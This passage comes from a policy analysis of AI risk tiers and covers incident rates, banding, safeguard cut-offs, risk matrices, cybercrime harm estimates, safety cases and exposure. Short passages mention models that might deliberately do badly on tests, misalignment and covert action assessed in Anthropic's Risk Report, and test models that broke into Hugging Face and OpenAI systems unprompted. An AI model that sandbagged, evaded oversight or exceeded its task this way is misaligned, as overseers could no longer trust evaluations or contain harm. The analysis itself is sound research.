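Catastrophes are too rare for us to estimate their rate by counting them, even if we pool data from many models. If no catastrophe occurs in *n* years of use, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose the models in a top tier have a combined 20 years of use without a catastrophe. The chance per model per year could still be as high as about 15 percent. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 combined years of use without a catastrophe, and by then the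 models would have changed many times.

A single catastrophe could also overturn any result based on everyday deaths. If lower-tier models had contributed to 20 deaths and upper-tier models to none, the upper tier's coverage would be zero. One attack that used an upper-tier model and killed 1,000 people would raise it to 98 percent.

### Ordering and coverage

The EU's two upper tiers cover 31 percent of the incidents in the newer MIT figures and 38 percent in the earlier ones. A regulator who relied on those tiers to find publicly reported harm would miss well over half of it. Much of the rest is fraud, fake images and false information, which people can produce with general-purpose tools that carry few duties under the EU's tiers. The upper tiers' true share could be higher if unreported harm were counted, especially harm in hiring, credit and public services.

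The EU's tiers may still be in the right order. The upper tiers account for 31 percent of incidents, so they have more incidents per system than the lower tiers if they contain less than 31 percent of all AI systems in use. Their systems would be about four times as likely as the others to be involved in an incident if they made up 10 percent of the total, but less likely if they made up 40 percent. The 10 percent figure seems much closer to the truth, since the Act's list is short and covers few everyday uses. But this is only a plausible guess, because there is no reliable count of the systems in each tier.

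Capability tiers cover less of the harm if everyday harm is included. Of the 257 incidents that Atherton sorted in the two roundups, only 23 (9 percent) were in the groups for cyberattacks and AI agents. Many of those 23 were accidents that no company's capability threshold covers, such as a coding assistant deleting a customer's database. Most of the other incidents were scams, political fakes, bogus legal citations, sexual images, chatbot harms and accidents involving robots or vehicles. Nearly all of these can happen with a model that is nowhere near a threshold for catastrophic harm.

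Some evidence from cyberattacks supports the idea that AI systems in higher capability tiers do more harm. There is little usable evidence for weapons, and no clear reason to expect the pattern to hold for fraud or bad advice. Even for cyberattacks, the public record isn't enough to determine whether a High model does more harm per hour of use than a model just below High.

AI companies have much of the missing information. When Anthropic bans an account, it can see which Claude models the person used, and it knows how much everyone else used them. If it published the number of banned accounts per million hours of use for each model, outsiders could start to check whether models in higher tiers attract more misuse. They would have to account for how closely the company monitors each model, because closer monitoring finds more misuse. The figures also wouldn't cover copies that people run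 on their own machines.

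## What does banding lose, and what does a wrong tier cost?

Incident records can't yet show whether a model in OpenAI's High tier does more harm than one just below it. We can still calculate limits on how well any tiers could predict harm, and how cautious a company should be when it doesn't know which tier a model belongs in.

### How much information do bands discard?

Suppose testers score 1,000 models on capability, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone who knows only a model's band can do no better than guess the band's average score. Variance measures the spread of the scores as their average squared distance from the mean. Banding keeps the variance between band averages but loses the variance among models in the same band.

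With two bands, the best place to cut is the mean. If the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, models in the upper band average about 0.8 and those in the lower band about −0.8. The bands then preserve about 64 percent of the variance (0.8²) and lose 36 percent. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, calculated the smallest possible loss for up to 16 bands. The last column below uses their results for a distribution in which extreme scores are much more common.

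| Bands | Share of models in each band (normal scores) | Variance lost, normal scores | Variance lost, heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 36% | 59% |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 19% | 41% |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 12% | 31% |
| 5 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 8% | 24% |

If a few models are far more dangerous than all the others, the last column is the better guide. Both columns also assume the best possible cuts, but companies don't choose their thresholds to preserve information. For example, if scores are normally distributed, a single threshold that only the top 5 percent of models cross loses about 78 percent of the variance.

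Banding real data can lose more information than the table suggests. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) compared 612 people's health literacy with how accurately they read food labels. The full literacy score, from 0 to 9, explained 8.8 percent of the variation in accuracy. Splitting people into "low" (6 or below) and "high" (7 or above) reduced that to 2.0 percent, probably partly because accuracy rose with literacy at low scores but levelled off around 6 or 7, so the line separated people who read labels about equally well. A capability line would likewise separate about equally dangerous models if companies drew it where danger had levelled off. It would lose much less information if they drew it at a sudden jump in danger.

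Losing variance does not always lead to worse decisions. If a company is only choosing whether to switch on one set of filters, it only needs to know which side of the line a model is on. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, similarly says that doctors need categories to make decisions but researchers don't need them to analyse data. The lost detail matters when someone uses the band for another purpose, such as comparing two models that are both rated High.

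### Why a missing variable can matter more

Bands can only lose information that the score contained. Suppose a perfect capability score explained 30 percent of the variation in harm between models, and harm rose in a straight line with the score. Four well-placed bands preserve 88 percent of the score's variance, so they would explain about 26 percent of the variation in harm (0.88 × 30). Replacing the bands with the perfect score would add less than four percentage points and leave 70 percent of the variation unexplained.

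Suppose that exposure explained another 20 percent and was unrelated to capability. Sorting models into "widely used" and "little used" would add about 13 percentage points (0.64 × 20). Four bands for capability and two for exposure would together explain about 39 percent, more than a perfect measure of capability alone.

These percentages are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If capability explained 90 percent of the variation, replacing four bands with a perfect score would gain almost 11 points, and all the other variables together could add at most 10. A share that high seems unlikely for everyday harm, given how many documented cases involved models well below any threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the way a company is run, and that a model can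 cause harm even if its developer never releases it. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as judging the whole from a test of one component. Their argument supports measuring more than capability, but it doesn't show how much of the variation each part explains.

### How sure should a company be before it adds safeguards?

A company that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can make two mistakes. It can protect a harmless model, at a cost of *C_over*, or fail to protect a dangerous one, at a cost of *C_under*. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the company adds safeguards, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C_over*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *C_under*. Adding them is the better choice when

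*p* × *C_under* > (1 − *p*) × *C_over*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_over* ÷ (*C_over* + *C_under*).

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should add safeguards when the chance that its model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2 percent. A company that puts the chance at 3 percent should therefore add them, although it is 97 percent sure they are unnecessary.

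Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of an invasive procedure for a suspected cancer. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the patient should have the procedure when the chance of cancer is above 20 percent.

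The rule also works in reverse. Anyone who acts only above a probability *p* is treating one missed danger as equal to (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* false alarms, as *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* explains. At a cut-off of 10 percent, a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 50 percent the two count equally. The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 covered everything below 50 percent, so the survey was too coarse to support a decision for which the right cut-off is 2 percent.

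*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns doctors against counting the same uncertainty twice, and the warning applies to AI. "Dangerous" could mean that a model has a dangerous capability or that it will actually lead to a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, safeguards were worth up to $50 million for a model with the capability. That figure already includes the one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, so *p* should be only the chance that the model has the capability. If the safeguards cost $5 million, *C_over* is $5 million, *C_under* is the remaining $45 million, and the cut-off is 10 percent. Someone who left out the one in 1,000 chance and used $50 billion instead of $50 million would get a cut-off a thousand times too low.

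The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company bears most of the cost of delaying its model, but the public would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. If a miss does society 50 times as much damage as a false alarm, but the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a miss, the company's own cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17 percent. The company and a regulator could then agree on the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether it needs safeguards.

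Few people apply the rule strictly. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used it widely, partly because its cut-offs seem implausibly far from the ones they use in practice. Engineers who are 97 percent sure that a model is harmless may likewise find it implausible that they should hold it back.

### What a positive test means when danger is rare

Even a good test produces many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test correctly identifies 90 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the harmless ones.

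| Test result | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Of the 140 flagged models, 45 (32 percent) are dangerous, so anyone who assumes a flagged model is dangerous would be wrong about two times in three. Every flagged model should still get the safeguards, because 32 percent is far above the 2 percent cut-off.

The test is also well worth running. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed danger as 50, protecting no models would produce a loss of 2,500 units, and protecting all of them would produce a loss of 950, because 950 are harmless. Following the test would produce a loss of 345, with 95 from the false alarms and 250 from the five misses.

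Most of the saving comes from the 855 harmless models that the test clears, so it is important that the test clears few dangerous ones. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls the share of dangerous cases among those cleared the "false omission rate". Here it is 5 in 860, or 0.6 percent, which is below the cut-off.

That margin could easily disappear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst-case risk. If the test caught only 60 percent of the dangerous models, it would clear the other 20, which would make up 2.3 percent of all cleared models. Following the test would then cost 1,095 units, more than protecting every model. Following the original test would also cost more than protecting every model if a missed danger cost more than 171 times as much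 as a false alarm. For the most serious dangers, a company may therefore need an extremely good test to justify leaving out the safeguards when a model passes.

A base rate of 5 percent is probably too low for a company's newest and strongest model, because the company built it to do more than any earlier one. If half of such models were dangerous, 90 percent of the models the same test flagged would be dangerous. But 10 percent of the models it cleared would also be dangerous, which is far above a 2 percent cut-off for exemption.

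### When a rating can be worse than a guess

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as "low", "medium" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10 percent. He also showed that they can do worse than random choice when more severe risks tend to be less likely.

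*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his simplest example, a grid with two rows and two columns. A risk is "high" if both likelihood and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" if only one is high. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, with the dividing lines at 0.5, and the example assumes that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity.

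In this example, a risk with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05, and the matrix rates it "medium", although multiplying the two numbers gives a risk of only 0.035. A risk with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and is rated "low", although its product is 0.14, four times as large. Every "medium" risk here is smaller than every "low" one, so someone who always dealt with the "medium" risks first would always choose wrongly, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

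Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) attributes the problem to the shape of the cells. Risks of equal size lie along a curve on the grid, but the cells have straight edges. Some points in a higher-rated cell therefore represent smaller risks than some points in a lower-rated one. If the real risks lie at those points, the ratings put them in the wrong order.

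*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives another of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to more than 52 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the leak that loses more fuel would be rated "medium" overall and the other "high".

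In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox says matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and severity rise together. Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether a matrix would misrank real risks, using data on infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order, although its "low" band covered a thousandfold range of risk. It misranked risks only after the researchers added artificial data points that followed the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

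### Are the strongest models the most restricted?

A capability tier rates what a model can do and leaves out how many people can use it, so it is not a risk matrix. But if companies restrict their strongest models the most, someone who treats the tier as a ranking of current risk can make the mistake that Cox described. Suppose model A is ten times as dangerous per user as model B, but A has 10,000 approved users and B has 10 million. The total risk from A is a hundredth of that from B, although A is in the higher tier. The tiers rank total risk in the wrong order whenever restricting the stronger model reduces its number of users by a larger factor than its capability raises the danger per user.

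Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way, and OpenAI at first did the same with advanced cybersecurity work on Astra. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends a similar general policy, in which developers would decide who gets access to a model partly by its cyber capability, as a stand-in for real-world risk. The more companies adopted such a policy, the less a cyber tier would show about which models were causing the most harm at the time.

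Most other uses probably don't follow this pattern. Companies usually want as many customers as possible for their best models, and OpenAI released Astra for general use two days after rating it Critical. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer limit who uses it, whatever its tier. Restricting outsiders' access may also do little to reduce the danger from a company's own use of a model. Cox's result is a reason not to compare current harm across cyber tiers, but it doesn't show that tiers generally rank models in reverse.

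Little harm from a restricted model is also not a reason for a regulator to open it to everyone, since the restrictions may be keeping the harm low. In Vatanpour and colleagues' data, HIV had a calculated risk of 0.1, compared with 90 for the Epstein-Barr virus, which is usually mild but which about nine in ten donors carried. The researchers think that efforts to make transfusions safer had concentrated on the worst infections. If a blood bank stopped screening for HIV because of its low figure, the risk would soon rise.

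### What do the two mistakes cost in practice?

Putting a useful model in too high a tier can delay it and make it more expensive to run, because monitoring adds computing costs. If later tests had not supported Astra's Critical rating, the work that OpenAI paused in August 2026 would have been delayed by a false alarm.

Placing a model in a higher tier may add a filter that refuses harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless. Those might come from vaccine researchers, or from engineers trying to fix a flaw before anyone attacks it.

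In cybersecurity, over-classification can make people less safe, because defenders who can't use a model may fail to fix flaws that attackers later find by other means. This raises *C_over*, and so raises the probability needed to justify restricting the model. The effect is probably weaker for biological weapons, where a defence such as a new vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software fix.

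A model placed in too low a tier lacks protections it needs. Attackers may get useful answers that a filter would have blocked, or steal a model that the company had not secured well enough. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what can happen when safeguards are missing, although a wrong tier did not cause it.

A miss is worse if the company can't correct it, as with copies that people have downloaded. If that made a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 50 times, the cut-off would fall from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A company could therefore use the same evidence about what a model can do and reasonably decide to offer it through its own service but not for download.

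The right cut-off also depends on the duty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules about process, such as a duty to register large models with the government, often have little downside, but accepts that a rule against releasing certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. Registration prevents less harm by itself, so *C_under* is smaller for that duty too, but it can still be worthwhile at a probability too low to justify a ban. A scheme that ties every duty to the same cut-off can't take these differences into account.

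Moving a line up or down reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California's policymakers that compute thresholds might lead to both mistakes at once. In that case, moving the line can't remove both, and the regulator needs better information about the models.

### What happens when duties jump at a line?

The more it costs a company to cross a threshold, the further it will go to stay below it. Suppose crossing a compute threshold costs a company $20 million in new duties, and each extra 1 percent of training compute earns it $2 million. A company that planned to exceed the threshold by 5 percent would gain $10 million and pay $20 million, so it would do better to shrink the training run. Exceeding the threshold would be worth the cost only if the run were more than 10 percent over. A jump in duties therefore discourages companies from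 training models just above the threshold, but not from training the largest ones.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers fear such a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53, with companies avoiding its revenue threshold as well as its compute threshold. French firms similarly cluster below 50 employees to avoid the rules that apply to larger firms. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* points out that the sizes of American firms show no such break at 50. It adds that the French rules also keep firms above the line smaller than they would otherwise be, because the rules continue to raise their costs. An AI law with heavy continuing duties could likewise slow the companies that cross its threshold as well as those that avoid it.

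A company may be able to get its model rated below a capability threshold without weakening it. It can spend less time looking for dangerous abilities, or choose the more favourable reading of an ambiguous result.

Cox proposed a rule for risk matrices that would make jumps between ratings less abrupt. As Eight to Late explains it, a small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk from the lowest rating to the highest without passing through one in between. No matrix with two rows and two columns can meet this condition. Neither can a scheme with only two tiers, because every model that crosses the line goes from the lightest duties to the heaviest.

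The jump matters a great deal to the developer, but mistakes near a well-placed line may cost society little, because at the cut-off the expected costs of adding safeguards and leaving them out are equal. Suppose the cut-off is a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and a false alarm again costs one unit. Leaving the safeguards off a model with a 3 percent chance then costs society only about half a unit more than adding them, while for a model with a 60 percent chance the difference is about 30 units. Testers should therefore worry more about clearing a model that is well above the line, which could happen if it deliberately did badly on the test, than about misplacing a borderline one.

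## Would graded or exposure-based assessment do better?

Capability tiers rate what a model can do, even if a regulator moves the lines between them or adds another tier. Under several other proposals, a company could estimate the harm a release would cause and compare it with a fixed limit, write out a full argument that a model is safe enough in one setting, or measure who and what the model can reach. These approaches use information that capability tiers leave out, but much of it is harder to check than a test score.

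### A limit on risk itself

As an example of a risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A company would estimate the increase and, if it exceeded the limit, add safeguards and estimate again. Many companies in other industries already work this way.

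Risk thresholds can create bands too. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable", which leaves a hundredfold range in between. A plant can move into a better band by adding safeguards, but a model in OpenAI's High tier stays there whatever safeguards OpenAI adds, because the tier describes the model's abilities.

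Koessler and colleagues expect that setting a risk limit in advance would make it harder for a company to decide, after building a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit would also show when a company was spending heavily on a small danger and neglecting a larger one. A risk limit also lets developers choose their own safeguards, whereas a tier with a fixed list of controls may commit them to poor ones.

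Koessler and colleagues still advise against basing a decision solely on a risk threshold. Current risk estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when the evidence is uncertain. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those choices.

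### From cybercrime losses to a release decision

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues worked through such an estimate for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross one without crossing the other. The researchers wanted to express both in the same unit, dollars of extra harm per year.

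The researchers first estimated that cybercrime would do about $500 billion of damage a year without AI. The figure comes from a review that combined British and American surveys of victims with worldwide spending on security. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

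Next they divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, using the same formula for each:

baseline harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts, a 10 percent chance of success and $10,000 of damage per successful attack, for a total of $80 billion. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts, a 50 percent chance of success and $4 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $100 billion.

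The third step adds AI. If *q* is the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a share of the baseline number, then

added harm = *q* × baseline attempts × chance of success with AI × damage per success.

For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they assumed 20 percent more phishing attempts, each with a 12 percent chance of success. That gives 0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For break-ins at large companies, they assumed 10 percent more attempts, each with a 60 percent chance of success, which adds $12 billion. The 60 percent comes from AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. In an earlier evaluation, it had completed the attack three times.

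| Kind of attack | Added harm per year if the public could use the model |
|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations, software suppliers and infrastructure | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

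Finally, they multiplied the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public.

| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
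| The developer's own staff only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users is a range because petty criminals rarely pass identity checks, but a state's hackers can pose as legitimate customers.

Anterola and colleagues compare the results with $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They use this figure only as a rough reference because the law applies it to a single incident, while their results are yearly totals made up mostly of small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9).

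### How much of the estimate is guesswork?

The researchers acknowledge that nearly every number after the initial $500 billion is their own judgement. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. Their result for public release is robust to large errors, since the added harm would still be $13.6 billion if baseline damage were only $100 billion. The result for vetted users is much less robust. It implies average exposure of about 0.5 percent of the public level, and if the true figure were three times as high, the harm would reach about $1 billion.

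The estimate also depends little on the ability that a cyber tier measures. The same method would estimate $49.9 billion in added harm from a model that was open to the public but never completed the simulated attack, because the figures for phishing and fraud would stay the same. Completing the attack in six of ten attempts, rather than none, raises the total by only 36 percent. A regulator who applied the $1 billion limit literally would therefore have to restrict any public chatbot that was as useful for phishing and fraud as the researchers assume.

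Another problem is that the estimate compares Mythos Preview with a world that has no AI. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it would add beyond what criminals can already do with existing models. The same method gives $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so if criminals switched from GPT-5.5 to a public Mythos Preview, the extra harm would be about $12 billion. That is still far above the limit, but less than a fifth of the headline figure.

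The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this omission matters most for phishing and fraud, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from the first two groups in the table, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

These researchers had no model to sell, but a company making the same calculation would know which inputs favoured its product. Anterola and colleagues calculate the exposure factor by multiplying four numbers and then adding an allowance for leaks. The numbers measure how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how much misuse the monitoring misses. Leaving leaks aside, a company that understated each number by 30 percent would cut the result by 76 percent (1 − 0.7^4), even though each change might look reasonable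 on its own.

Auditors could check some of these inputs by measuring how often false identities pass the vetting or how often users get round the filters. But no official body can demand such audits for a limit that applies to all companies. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for exceeding a common limit.

Anterola and colleagues did not base their proposed rule on the dollar figures. Their lowest threshold is a capability threshold, which would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at all, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Like other capability thresholds, it can misclassify models. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval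 to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition.

A shared threshold would still have treated companies more consistently. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards after the model completed the simulation in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did better but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because that policy has no cyber threshold. Both models would have crossed the proposed threshold.

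### Where harm can't be estimated

The same formula produces no total for biological weapons. Researchers can compare a cyber estimate with records of break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody knows how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Experts can estimate these numbers but have no record to check them against.

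A risk model can still show which missing evidence matters. Help with planning adds little risk while the later, physical stages of an attack remain very hard. Some stages, however, can be completed in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has about a 27 percent chance of completing the stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore want experts to estimate how much AI helps with the hardest stages, instead of relying on exam questions that models already answer well.

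For automated AI research, they measured the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. Their threshold is progress at five times a company's earlier pace for at least three months. That would produce at least 12 months' worth of extra progress at the earlier pace ((5 − 1) × 3), the same amount as Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace for a year ((2 − 1) × 12).

On Anthropic's own version of a general capability index, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. A regulator could watch this ratio rise long before it reached five. But the ratio does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, and it lags, because any help that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's researchers would appear only in later models' scores.

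### Arguing each case separately

A developer can write a safety case instead of reducing a model to a number. Google DeepMind already requires one before a public release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about one system in a given context, so it can account for a model's abilities, users and safeguards together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

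Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this. The August 2026 report makes eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model might act on goals its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe undetected misbehaviour is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

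A risk assessment's conclusions can change when a capability tier would not. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters. The models were no more capable than before, but Anthropic had learned that they were less well protected than it had thought.

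The company choosing the evidence also wants to release the model. In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

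The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A safety case that rests mainly on a model's limited capability depends on much the same measurement as a tier, and it will weaken as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1, 10 and 20 percent, each given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is one in 5,000. If the first rises to 50 percent and the others stay the same, the chance of catastrophe becomes one in 100. The company would then need strong evidence about training and safeguards, which is where the reviewers found the report weakest.

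METR had reached a similar verdict on automated research in its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but said the report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. METR also objected that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to fully automate it.

METR had much more access to private data for the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. A written assessment can explain this, but someone told only that a model had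 crossed a threshold might assume the risk was already high.

Safety cases are also slow to read and hard to compare. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. If ten developers each sent a regulator two reports of that length a year, the regulator would have more than 3,700 pages to check and no simple way to rank the models. Even a good safety case can go out of date when the developer gives the model new tools.

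OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. Meanwhile, it has tied more of its protections to where a model is running. In November 2026 it described isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and guarding against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

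The Hugging Face break-in shows why an assessment should consider the setting in which a model runs. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An assessment that counted only paying customers would have put the research model's exposure at zero, because OpenAI had not released it.

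### What exposure includes

An exposure-based assessment therefore has to cover what a model can reach as well as how many people use it.

| Factor | What raises exposure | What a simple measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More people and more hours of use | One person can run thousands of AI agents at once |
| Vulnerable groups | Use by children, patients or people in a mental health crisis | The company may not know who these users are |
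| Autonomy | The system acts without a person approving each step | People may approve steps without checking them |
| Tool access | Connections to the internet, payment systems or laboratory equipment | A model may reach systems that nobody meant it to use |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, copy and alter the model | Nobody can count the copies or the people using them |
| Defences | Targets install fixes slowly or have weak security | Protection varies greatly from one target to another |

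Regulators in other industries already adjust for who is exposed to a risk. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for places where vulnerable people gather, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could similarly set stricter requirements for a chatbot made for children than for the same model in an accounting program.

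Autonomy may become the hardest factor to measure. Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attacks made possible by AI as a fraction of the attacks that people already attempt. They warn that this approach could fail for fully autonomous systems, because one attacker could launch far more attempts than a person could manage. The number of users would then be a poor guide to the number of attacks.

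### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how exposure can change while capability stays fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic selected organisations to use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model would have had the same capabilities, and so the same capability tier, if anyone could use it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting a model of this kind to vetted users cuts the added harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, a factor of about 200. The exact factor is a guess, but the restriction probably makes a large difference.

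By the same figures, a public model that never completed the simulated attack would add about 150 times as much harm as the restricted Mythos Preview ($49.9 billion compared with $0.32 billion). Nearly all of the public model's harm would come from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, which don't require exceptional skill.

The restriction also gave defenders time. OpenAI describes a temporary "defender's window", in which AI can help organisations find and fix weaknesses before attackers gain wide access to the same abilities. If enough organisations do this, targets will be better defended when the public gets the model.

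Low exposure may not last, however. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Exposure to this level of capability rose within about two months, so an exposure-based assessment made in April would have needed replacing, while a capability tier could have stayed the same.

Exposure can also rise without the company's consent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance per year that someone steals a restricted model and posts it online for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from a downloadable model at $135.8 billion, so this risk alone adds about $1.4 billion of expected harm per year, over four times their whole estimate for vetted users. Thieves might keep the model to themselves, which would lower the figure. Even so, a model's capabilities are a better guide than its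 current number of users to how well it should be protected against theft.

### A tier and a score that disagree

The numbers in the following comparison are all invented for illustration. System A is a coding agent that its developer rates High for cybersecurity and offers to 5,000 vetted organisations. System B is a companion chatbot below every capability threshold. It has 20 million users, and one in a thousand of them is in a mental health crisis.

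| | A: coding agent | B: companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | High | Below High |
| Exposed group | 5,000 organisations | 20,000 users in crisis |
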